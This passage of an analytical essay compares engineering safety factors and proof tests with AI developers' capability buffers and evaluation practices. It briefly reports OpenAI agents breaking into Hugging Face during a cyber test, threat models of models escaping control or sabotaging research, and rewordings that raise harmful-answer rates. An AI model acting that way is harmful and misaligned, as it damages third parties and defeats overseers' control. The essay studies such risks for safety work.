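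Hansson is right that such a guess is not a measurement. But a designer who chooses a factor of 2 instead of 3 is also judging how wrong the calculation might be, and less openly. The factor is better justified than the guess when there is a long record of similar structures built with it that stayed up, because that record includes the effects of mistakes nobody identified. Without such a record, choosing a factor still requires a guess about the error in the calculation.

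A compromise, proposed in 1983 by *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety*, is to describe a structure's safety with two numbers, one for the calculated probability of failure and one for its proneness to gross error. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about European building codes, went further and argued that too much attention to safety factors disguises the real risk, because gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public. If they are right, an independent check of the drawings may do more for safety than a larger factor.

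### How the required factor depends on the evidence

NASA's current standard for spacecraft structures sets different factors depending on what engineers have tested. The figures below are multiples of limit load. The composite figures apply to uniform material, and the glass figures apply to parts, such as lenses, that hold no pressure and endanger nobody if they break.

| Material and evidence | Must not break below | Must not yield below | Strength test |
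|---|---|---|---|
| Metal, separate test structure | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Metal, flight structure itself tested | 1.4 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| Metal, analysis alone | no fixed figure | no fixed figure | none |
| Composite, separate test structure | 1.4 | not specified | 1.4 |
| Composite, flight structure itself tested | 1.5 | not specified | 1.2 |
| Glass, proof tested | 3.0 | not specified | 1.2 |
| Glass, analysis alone | 5.0 | not specified | none |

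A metal structure that is tested and then flown needs the higher factor against yielding because the test must not damage it. This approach saves the cost of a separate test structure, but the designer may have to add metal to the flight structure.

The standard also requires more strength where engineers trust their calculations less. In safety-critical composite structures, the factor rises to 2.0 around joints and changes of thickness, where stresses are hard to calculate. For a crew module that must resist being crushed from outside, the factor rises from 1.5 to 2.0 if analysis is the only evidence. These increases are hard to explain except as allowances for modelling errors, though Zipay and colleagues may be right that the basic factor was never meant to cover such errors.

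NASA specifies no safety factor for untested metal structures. Projects generally have to use a larger factor, but under the standard, a larger factor does not by itself justify skipping the test. Engineers must also give a reason to trust the analysis. For example, the structure may be simple, with well-known loads that are easy to trace through it. It may closely resemble an earlier structure whose test results matched the predictions. Or the engineers may have tested the parts that are hardest to analyse.

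Other organisations do give a number. Sandia's *Mechanical Specification* for one instrument structure requires a factor of 1.5 for metal with testing and 2.0 without. Modlin and Zipay report that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center recommends 2.6 for untested structures, and that the launch shroud of Skylab, the US space station of the 1970s, was untested and had a factor of 3.0.

They also trace the figure of 2.0 to the early Space Shuttle programme, when the Air Force had to modify some payloads that it had already tested to ultimate load. Engineers agreed to accept the modifications by analysis if these had a factor of 2.0. The original figure therefore depended on a test of nearly the whole payload, but payload designers began to use it for structures that had never been tested, and it often became an unwritten rule. The spacecraft factor of 1.4 has a similar history. It came from a study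 of the booster for the X-20, a cancelled spaceplane, and its originators intended it to go with a factor of 1.1 against yielding, which later programmes dropped.

### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in September 1992, but its weapons laboratories must still report every year on whether the weapons in the stockpile would work. In the early 2000s they developed a method for this called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Unlike a safety factor, it compares the margin directly with the uncertainty.

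In a modern weapon, a nuclear explosion in a part called the primary must release enough energy to set off a second, larger one. The margin M is the energy the laboratories expect from the primary minus the minimum needed to set off the second explosion. The uncertainty U combines the possible errors in both figures. The laboratories want M/U to be comfortably above 1.

Suppose the expected energy is 8 units and the minimum is 5, so M is 3. (The real figures are secret.) If the expected energy could be wrong by 1.2 and the minimum by 0.9, and the errors are independent, U is √(1.2² + 0.9²), or 1.5, and M/U is 2. If both uncertainties double, M/U falls to 1, which would be alarming, but the ordinary safety factor stays at 8/5, or 1.6.

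When U is one standard deviation, M/U is the same as the reliability index used for beams and bridges. A ratio of 2 would then mean a failure probability of about 1 in 44. If U is instead a limit that the experts believe the error will almost never exceed, a ratio of 2 implies a much lower failure probability. The ratio therefore means little until the laboratories explain how they calculated U. A National Research Council committee reported in 2009 that the method was sound and valuable, but that the laboratories applied it differently.

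The method relies heavily on past nuclear tests. The United States carried out more than 1,000, including tests of the weapon types still in its stockpile. The laboratories adjusted their computer models to match those results, and they use the remaining mismatches to help estimate U. They also run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In some they implode a heavy metal that stands in for plutonium, and in others they use plutonium but never let it sustain a chain reaction. These experiments can show whether age or a replacement part has changed the early stages of the process. For the nuclear explosion itself, the laboratories rely on calculations checked against the old tests.

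The ratio is therefore most trustworthy for weapons that are still similar to the ones tested. In the 2000s the US government proposed the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which drew on earlier tested designs but would have larger margins and enter service without an explosive test. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed the plan in 2007 and concluded that certification was not yet assured. Congress later stopped the funding. A larger M was not enough to assure certification because changing the design could also make U larger or harder to estimate.

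The old tests also revealed effects that no estimate of U would have included. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the bomb released about two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7 that made up most of the lithium in its fuel, which produced more fuel for the explosion. The designers had assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing, and they could not have covered this effect by measuring more precisely the reactions they knew about. They learned of it from a full-scale test, which spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

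### The TGN1412 drug trial

Toxicologists use safety factors to estimate safe doses for people from animal experiments. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe the usual method for chemicals. The toxicologist finds the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals, then divides it by a series of factors. These commonly include a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Further factors allow for short experiments or missing data. The method assumes that a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one, and that the animals would show the harm if the dose were high enough.

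In March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The German company TeGenero was developing the drug, an antibody that activates immune cells, to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Six of the men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 1/500 of the monkeys' dose, and the other two received a placebo.

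This was cautious by the rules for drug trials. The standard method reduced the monkey dose to about 16 milligrams per kilogram to allow for the difference in body size, then divided it by a safety factor of 10 to get 1.6. TeGenero chose a dose 16 times lower than that. Yet within about 90 minutes all six men had headaches, pain and nausea. Their immune systems were releasing large amounts of signalling proteins, which caused inflammation throughout the body. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damage to their lungs and kidneys. All six survived, but one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

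TGN1412 acts on CD28, a receptor on the surface of immune cells. TeGenero had considered monkeys a suitable stand-in for humans because the part of the receptor the drug binds to is the same in both species. In 2010, scientists at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control reported the likely explanation for why the two species reacted differently. A type of human immune cell that can release large amounts of these signalling proteins carries CD28, but the corresponding monkey cells do not. The monkeys therefore couldn't have this reaction at any dose.

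The factor of 500 was thus a comparison with the wrong failure point. It would have been ample if people had reacted as monkeys do but were even 100 times more sensitive. If the monkeys had also tolerated ten times as much, TeGenero could have quoted a factor of 5,000 for the same human dose, and the men would have been in just as much danger. The dose was large relative to the human receptor. An official inquiry calculated that it would have occupied about 90 percent of the CD28 receptors in the men's bodies.

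A much lower dose would probably have been safe. Another company later restarted trials of the drug at one thousandth of the 2006 dose and gave healthy volunteers up to 7 micrograms per kilogram without causing the same reaction. The highest of these doses was about 1/7,000 of the dose the monkeys tolerated. Nobody could have worked out that factor from the monkeys. Doing so required evidence from human cells, and the result depended on how the cells were tested. They had shown little reaction to TGN1412 dissolved in liquid, but after the accident the British institute's scientists found that they reacted strongly when the drug was fixed to a surface.

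Waiting a day after dosing the first man would have been a simpler precaution, and it required no knowledge of the mechanism. The staff would have seen his reaction and could have spared the other five. Instead, they dosed the men about ten minutes apart, while the first symptoms took about an hour to appear. In 2007 European regulators issued guidance that recommends an adequate wait between the first volunteers. It also tells companies to consider the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, as well as the highest dose that did animals no harm.

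## Safety buffers in AI developers' policies

TeGenero tried to keep its human dose well below a dangerous level that nobody had located. AI developers who set a safety buffer are trying to do the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the most explicit attempt when it set a numerical buffer in 2023, but it dropped the number thirteen months later. The leading developers still try to act early, but they now rely mostly on judgement to decide how early.

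Rules of this general kind are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds rules on how often to test models in nine developers' policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. (METR is a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed to avoid training a model with dangerous abilities before putting suitable protections in place, such as security strong enough to stop criminals from stealing the model. But models come in discrete sizes and thorough tests take time, so a developer could cross a capability threshold between tests. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, using tests that would trigger about sixfold below the level of concern.

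Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computation. A developer who doubles training computation and also finds a method twice as efficient increases effective compute fourfold.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests should trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 passes, and if tests are run after every fourfold increase, the next one comes at 396, which leaves a margin of 600/396, or about 1.5. In general, the smallest margin at the first test to trigger is the buffer divided by the testing interval, here 6/4. If Anthropic had tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test would have come at 792, when the model was already dangerous.

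The margin would usually be larger than in the worst case. The first test to trigger could come anywhere between 100 and 400 units, and a typical value of 200 leaves a margin of 3.

How long these margins last depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) gives an example in which computation and the efficiency of methods each grow threefold in a year, making effective compute grow ninefold. At that rate, a margin of m lasts ln(m)/ln(9) years. The policy also gives 81-fold growth as an example of progress at double that rate.

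| Margin left when a test triggers | Time left at 9x a year | Time left at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (best case) | 10 months | 5 months |
| 3 (typical case) | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1.5 (worst case) | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

These are averages over a year in which a developer trains several models, and a single training run can go faster. If a run on a fixed set of computers reaches 400 units after 60 days, it will reach 600 after 90. The developer then has 30 days to finish testing, unless it pauses the run. Anthropic intended the remaining margin to let training continue safely during the tests.

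The buffer of 6 is the product of a factor of 4 for growth between tests and a factor of 1.5 for growth during them. In the worst case, this growth uses up the whole buffer and leaves no margin for errors in the tests or in the estimate of where the threshold lies. An engineer would normally add a further factor for such errors.

If a test triggered, Anthropic had to activate stronger protections before continuing, or pause training if they were not ready. During a pause, it would study how dangerous the model was. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already crossed it, the company would lock down access at once and senior staff would consider deleting the model. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one and resume training. Commercial pressure might tempt a company to conclude this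 too easily, but Anthropic's board had to approve the change to the policy before training resumed.

#### Turning compute into a test score

Anthropic expressed the buffer in effective compute but defined its thresholds by what a model could do, such as substantially increase the risk of a catastrophic attack. To set a test that triggers with a sixfold buffer, a developer must know what a model with a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score.

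Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test, and scores have been rising by 10 points with each doubling of effective compute. A sixfold buffer in effective compute is about 2.6 doublings, or 26 points, so the test should trigger at 54. But if scores rise by 20 points per doubling in that range, a model that scores 54 would reach 80 with only about 2.4 times as much effective compute, which is less than the fourfold interval between tests. A model that scored 53 and passed could next be tested at about 1.6 times the effective compute at which it becomes dangerous.

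Anthropic ran into this difficulty within a year. In an October 2024 compliance review, it acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought the risk was minimal because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added that it might need quantitative predictions later.

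The version of the policy that took effect that month no longer required a sixfold buffer. According to the changelog, Anthropic had concluded that the science of testing was too immature to predict how large a buffer it needed. Anthropic kept the fourfold testing interval but raised the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

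### Arguing that a model is far from danger

The October 2024 policy required Anthropic to argue that each model was sufficiently far from the capability thresholds, instead of using a fixed trigger. Such an argument can work without the exact location of a threshold, as long as the model's distance from it is clearly larger than any plausible measurement error.

METR made such an argument about OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It was concerned that a model might speed up AI research more than tenfold, survive and spread outside its developer's control, or sabotage researchers' work. It argued that each of these would take abilities well beyond those of any model at the time, and that GPT-5 was not an enormous outlier. To measure GPT-5's abilities, METR gave it software tasks and compared its results with the time skilled people needed for the same tasks. METR estimated that GPT-5 had an even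 chance of completing a task that would take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours.

Suppose, for illustration, that the danger begins with tasks that take a person 40 hours. GPT-5's estimated limit was about one-eighteenth of that, and even the top of the confidence interval was about one-ninth. METR's conclusion would still have been right if the true threshold were several times lower.

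The same argument was much weaker six months later. In February 2026 METR estimated the corresponding figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. The best estimate was still below 40 hours, but the top of the interval was far above it. A longer set of tasks might narrow the interval, but it could not restore the earlier gap between the model's ability and the 40-hour level.

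Anthropic had similar trouble with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. One of Anthropic's thresholds at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed this threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgment depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model might carry out sabotage.

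Models have improved since then, so the argument from distance no longer works for the leading models of late 2026 on long software tasks. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has concluded that one of its models is past the highest threshold it has set. The argument can still work for smaller models, and for abilities in which the leading models remain clearly weak.

#### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026), explaining a complete rewrite of its policy that February, reported that models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it often could not tell whether they had crossed them, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". Biological weapons were one example. Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either, since a model that answers questions well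 might still be of little help to someone in a laboratory.

Anthropic looked for better evidence, including by supporting a large trial in which people did laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial was complete. This is the same problem as with the 30-day training run, but on a larger scale. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a model tested in a six-month trial has a third of the effective compute of the newest models by the time the trial ends.

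In May 2025, before it knew whether its model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic activated the stronger protections that its policy required above it, including programs that detect and block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. The early-warning approach largely worked here, because the company had built the protections in time and could use them as a precaution. The approach worked much less well for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give governments and competitors a reason to act, but it found that an ambiguous result was a weak argument for doing so.

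### What replaced the earlier scheme

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, still describes capability thresholds, but it has no numerical buffer and no list of tests that trigger action. The company considers it too early to specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must present the evidence about what the models can do, describe the protections, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If a newly released model is significantly more capable than those already covered, the company must publish an analysis of it without waiting for the next report.

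For its threshold on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its stronger protections on permanently, or improve them, so it doesn't have to decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. This approach suits protections that a company has already built, but it gives less guidance on when to start building the next ones.

The threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to leave room for a warning. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat it as crossed if it sees or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, with automation as a plausible major cause. If the company waited to observe that doubling, it would have no warning before the threshold was crossed. At 81-fold growth a year, even a full sixfold buffer would last only five months.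 Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, and it has revised the definition twice since February because it was difficult to apply.

The rewrite also changed Anthropic's commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It commits to delay a highly capable model in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it may choose to pause in others.

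*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

The zone of ambiguity only partly explains this. It is a good reason to stop relying on a fixed test score, but a company that can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold could also pause sooner. Anthropic's main reason for not promising to do so is competition. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also expects that one company may be unable to achieve some of the protections needed at higher levels on its own.

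### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind has kept an explicit buffer but has not published its size. It introduced "early warning evaluations" (Google DeepMind, 2024), which it would run often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level. In the first version of its framework, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute. By the arithmetic above, that interval would need a buffer of more than sixfold.

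Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. The company sets an alert threshold below each level as a buffer, meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The alert can draw on expert judgement as well as test results. If progress speeds up so much that the buffer looks inadequate, the company may test more often or change the alert threshold.

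This definition is sensible because it ties the buffer to the growth it has to cover. The company fully assesses a new model before first releasing it externally, and repeats the assessment for later versions that are substantially more capable. If full assessments came six months apart and effective compute grew ninefold a year, the buffer would have to be more than threefold. A large jump from one model to the next would need a larger buffer. The framework gives no figure for the buffer, so outsiders can't check whether it is big enough. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, makes the broader criticism that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

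When a model reaches an alert threshold, DeepMind examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response, which usually means stronger protections. If the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if new evidence supports it, as is Anthropic's option to replace a test that was too cautious. But a developer that kept raising the threshold as its models improved would no longer be warned before a model reached the critical level.

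ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's own document, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that protections remained active. In a proof test of a bridge, the equivalent would be a reading at which the crew stops to inspect the structure.

In April DeepMind also added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models that are good enough at avoiding basic oversight that, without further protections, the company could not rule out a significant loss of human control. These levels prompt some action before a model reaches a critical level, but they mainly address lesser harms.

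DeepMind has the same difficulty as Anthropic with automated research. A model reaches one of DeepMind's critical levels once people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past, so the alert has to come from an earlier sign. DeepMind plans to use its own research progress as evidence, alongside tests.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

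OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. Models that reach "High" could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and they require protections before release. Models that reach "Critical" could introduce new ways of causing severe harm, and they require protections during development as well. The lower threshold can therefore serve as a warning of the upper one, but how much warning it gives depends on how fast models improve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the framework left the response to Critical capability unspecified and gave no details of the tests.

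OpenAI had to apply the upper threshold in August 2026. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. On August 7, after a few days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent.

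Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The company released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

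OpenAI was right to act before it reached a firm conclusion. Otherwise it would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. But those 25 days were not a safety buffer in the sense used here, because Astra was probably already past the threshold when the first tests gave cause for concern, and it took OpenAI until September to establish this. A buffer would have triggered on an earlier, weaker model.

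Some harm also occurred below the threshold. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any other model Critical. The damage was far short of the catastrophe that the threshold concerns, but it was enough to make OpenAI pause some of its research. In February, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading developers, had warned in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that thresholds for cyber risks could be difficult to set and evaluate.

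OpenAI plans to revise its framework to cover training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large frontier reinforcement learning run. Like a buffer, this would move the decision earlier, but it would rely on an argument about each run instead of a fixed margin.

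### The European safety margin

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must define measurable tiers of risk, normally in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The chapter also explicitly requires them to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

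The margin must be appropriate to the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas.

| What the margin must allow for | Examples in the Code | Closest equivalent in a structure |
|---|---|---|
| The sources of the risk | The model becomes more capable after the assessment | Loads increase or the metal weakens after the test |
| The assessment | Testers fail to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments have been inaccurate | The calculation or the measured load is wrong |
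| The protections | Someone gets round them or switches them off | A relief valve sticks |

The Code's margin covers more than Anthropic's original buffer, which in the worst case covered only growth. DeepMind's framework lists some of the same concerns, including improvements after an assessment and the chance that someone will get around the protections. But the Code gives no number and no method for calculating one, so a developer could satisfy it with a large or small margin, provided it could justify the choice.

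The Code's reference to the accuracy of earlier assessments is probably its most useful idea. Engineers check their methods of calculation against specimens they have broken, and AI developers could similarly predict each new model's scores before testing it and record how accurate the predictions were. Anthropic's 2023 policy already required internal forecasts before each training run. Comparing such forecasts with the results would show how large the company's errors tend to be, though not whether the threshold itself was set correctly. The company could then set its buffer at several times the usual error.

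### What an unmeasured distance is worth

A developer can justify a buffer without measuring it exactly, because acting too early usually does much less harm than acting too late. The reasoning about the cost of proof tests applies here too. If protections cost a thousandth as much as the harm they would prevent, they are worth having whenever the chance of that harm without them is above 1 in 1,000. A developer will have that much doubt about a model long before anyone can prove it is dangerous. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a large expense but a small one compared with a catastrophe.

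A buffer also gives a developer time to build protections it could not improvise. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better ways of blocking dangerous requests, which were ready when it needed them. Even a badly placed trigger can have this effect if it comes early.

A false alarm does more harm when the response is to stop training, because it may delay useful products and let a less careful competitor take the lead. It is therefore important to know roughly how early a trigger is, but nobody has measured this. Anthropic intended its tests to provide a sixfold buffer, but later admitted that it could not show that they did.

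The unknown distance has two parts: the distance from the test result that triggers action to the developer's written threshold, and the distance from that threshold to the point at which people could get hurt. Better tests can reduce the uncertainty in the first. The second also depends on how determined attackers are, what else they can use and how good the defences are, so it can change while the model stays the same. An error in either can use up the buffer. At ninefold growth a year, a sixfold buffer would be cancelled if experts set the threshold ten months of progress too high, and in the worst case an error of ten weeks would be enough.

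Aircraft designers could at least support their factor of 1.5 with aircraft that had already flown safely. AI developers have no comparable record. They have released many models without a catastrophe, which shows that those models were tolerable under the conditions in which people used them, but not how much more capable a model could safely be.

OpenAI could now measure part of one such distance. It considers one of its models past the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and several older ones below it. If it gave them all the same tests and compared their effective compute, it could estimate how steeply scores rise near the threshold and how early a test would have had to trigger to give, say, six months' notice. The estimate would apply only to cyberattacks and to OpenAI's definition of Critical, and the distance for biological weapons could be quite different.

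## Whether the reasoning behind proof tests holds for AI

Comparing an AI test with a proof test requires deciding what corresponds to the load and what corresponds to the structure, and there are two reasonable answers.

In the capability reading, the load is what AI models can do, and the structure is society with its protections, such as filters on the models, software updates and the screening of orders for dangerous DNA. A developer that sets a capability threshold estimates how much capability these protections can withstand.

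When the idea of a proof test is applied to an AI model's conduct, the model is the structure and the load is pressure or temptation to misbehave. For example, a user may reword a forbidden request hundreds of times, or a model working alone may be able to finish a task sooner by cheating.

| | Capability reading | Conduct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Load | What the model can do | Pressure or temptation to misbehave |
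| Structure | Society and its protections | The model |
| Strength | The greatest capability that the protections can withstand | The greatest pressure under which the model still behaves well |
| Failure | Severe harm | The model misbehaves |
| What a test does | Measures the load | Applies a load |

Only a test of conduct is a proof test in the strict sense. Testing whether a model can attack a computer network measures a load, much as an engineer might weigh a lorry before it crosses a bridge. The weight is useful only to someone who knows what the bridge can carry, and a capability test doesn't measure what society's protections can carry. Those protections first carry the load when the developer releases the model, so the release is the real proof test. Developers' safety buffers are also based on treating capability as a load on those protections, which is why an error in the threshold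 can use up a buffer even if every test score is exact.

A developer that tests conduct applies pressure to the actual model. Failure is usually cheap, because the harmful answer goes to a researcher and not to a criminal, and by the break-even condition for proof tests that favours a severe test. (The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test were an exception.)

In AI, load and strength can also change together. The training that makes a model more capable can change how it behaves under pressure, whereas heavier lorries don't alter the steel in a bridge.

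In either reading, a developer that relies on tests below the threshold needs five premises:

1. The test and real use lie on one measurable scale.
2. A model that passes a harder test would also pass easier ones.
3. The model that people use is the one the developer tested.
4. The test resembles real use.
5. No new kind of failure appears between the level of the test and the threshold.

An engineer needs only premises 1 to 4 to trust a gas cylinder at a pressure of 100 after it has held 150. Premise 5 matters when the engineer wants to draw conclusions about pressures above 150. AI developers often need to draw such conclusions, because their next model will usually be more capable than any they have tested.

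### A common scale

Bridge engineers measure test loads and traffic in the same units, and they can calculate how much bending each causes. AI developers have partial substitutes for a shared unit. METR expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, and effective compute gives a rough scale for comparing models. Developers could also keep separate scales for biological weapons and cyberattacks, just as engineers treat bending and shear separately.

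Conduct is harder to measure, but researchers can at least measure how bad a response is and how often responses that bad occur. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* for two wasteful behaviours, writing far too much and repeating phrases. They used subset simulation, a method structural engineers developed to estimate small probabilities of failure.

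The method breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Researchers try a set of random prompts and keep, say, the 10 percent that produced the longest responses. They make small random changes to these prompts, accept only changes that keep the response at least as long as the cut-off, and again keep the top 10 percent. If 30 percent of the responses exceed the length of interest after three rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.0003. Eshra and colleagues could make an estimate with as few as 200 queries. They tested ten models whose weights anyone can download, and they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length only.

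The estimates depended heavily on the prompts, which a fixed formula made by turning random numbers into strings of words from another language model's vocabulary. When the researchers used a different model's vocabulary, the estimated probabilities changed substantially. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a controlled way to compare models, and warn against reading them as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour. They could measure response length on the same scale in the test and in use, but they had no such scale for the prompts that caused it.

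Temptation has no unit of measurement, so nobody can say whether a threat to shut a model down puts more pressure on it than a chance to cheat, or whether 1,000 rewordings of a request put more pressure on it than one message that seems to come from the developer. A developer therefore can't claim to have tested a model at 1.5 times the temptation it will meet in service, only that the model withstood the kinds of pressure its testers thought of.

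### From harder tests to easier ones

A beam that has held a load of 70 can hold a load of 60, provided the test did not damage it. AI developers use this reasoning in two ways. If a model withstands experts who try to make it misbehave, they expect it to withstand ordinary users. And if a model fails at the simpler parts of a cyberattack, they conclude that it could not carry out the whole attack.

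In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the computer scientist David Parnas explains why such reasoning is safer for structures than for software. He had just resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against nuclear missiles, because he believed nobody would ever be able to trust its software. Engineers describe most traditional systems with continuous functions, in which a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output. Such a system can contain "no hidden surprises" while its parts stay within their normal range. Software has a vast number of separate states, and nothing guarantees that it will behave similarly in neighbouring ones. For example, a program may handle 1,000 or 100,000 records correctly but crash at exactly 65,536.

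This contrast is partly a matter of degree. Thin shells buckle with little warning, and the steel of the Oak Ridge vessel V-2 broke by cleavage where warmer steel had torn. But engineers have learned from broken specimens where to expect such abrupt changes. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on research into proving programs continuous, points out that people who test software on a sample of inputs assume that the untested inputs in between carry little risk. That assumption is easier to defend for a program proved continuous, but for a language model it is hard even to say which changes of wording are small.

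Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much the wording of a request affects the chance of a harmful answer. They used a separate model to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated the chance for each version. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but it rose to 28 percent for the worst of the 25 rewordings, which had the same meaning. A developer that tested only the original wording would have badly misjudged the model.

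In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information. On average, questions that people found harder were also harder for the models, which supports the reasoning behind proof tests. But the models solved some very hard questions and failed some very simple ones. Only GPT-4 on easy science questions came close to full reliability. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

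Those models are now outdated. A year later, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found a similar pattern in models that reasoned at length before answering. They were very good at well-known puzzles but tended to fail when researchers changed a puzzle to make it trivial, partly because they had memorised the original. Newer models may do better on these puzzles. Still, a failure on one easy task is weak evidence that a model can't do a harder one. Developers can reduce the problem by comparing average scores over many tasks, since difficulty predicts averages much better than it predicts single answers.

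The most direct evidence about conduct comes from OpenAI. One of its usual tests uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so it is harder than ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared the results with misbehaviour in actual ChatGPT conversations across several releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases covered by the hard prompts, the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 with a new model. The hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of the 13, about the same as chance. Replaying ordinary conversations with the new model predicted it in 12. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that a model can improve on hard prompts while getting worse in ordinary use.

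### The model tested and the model used

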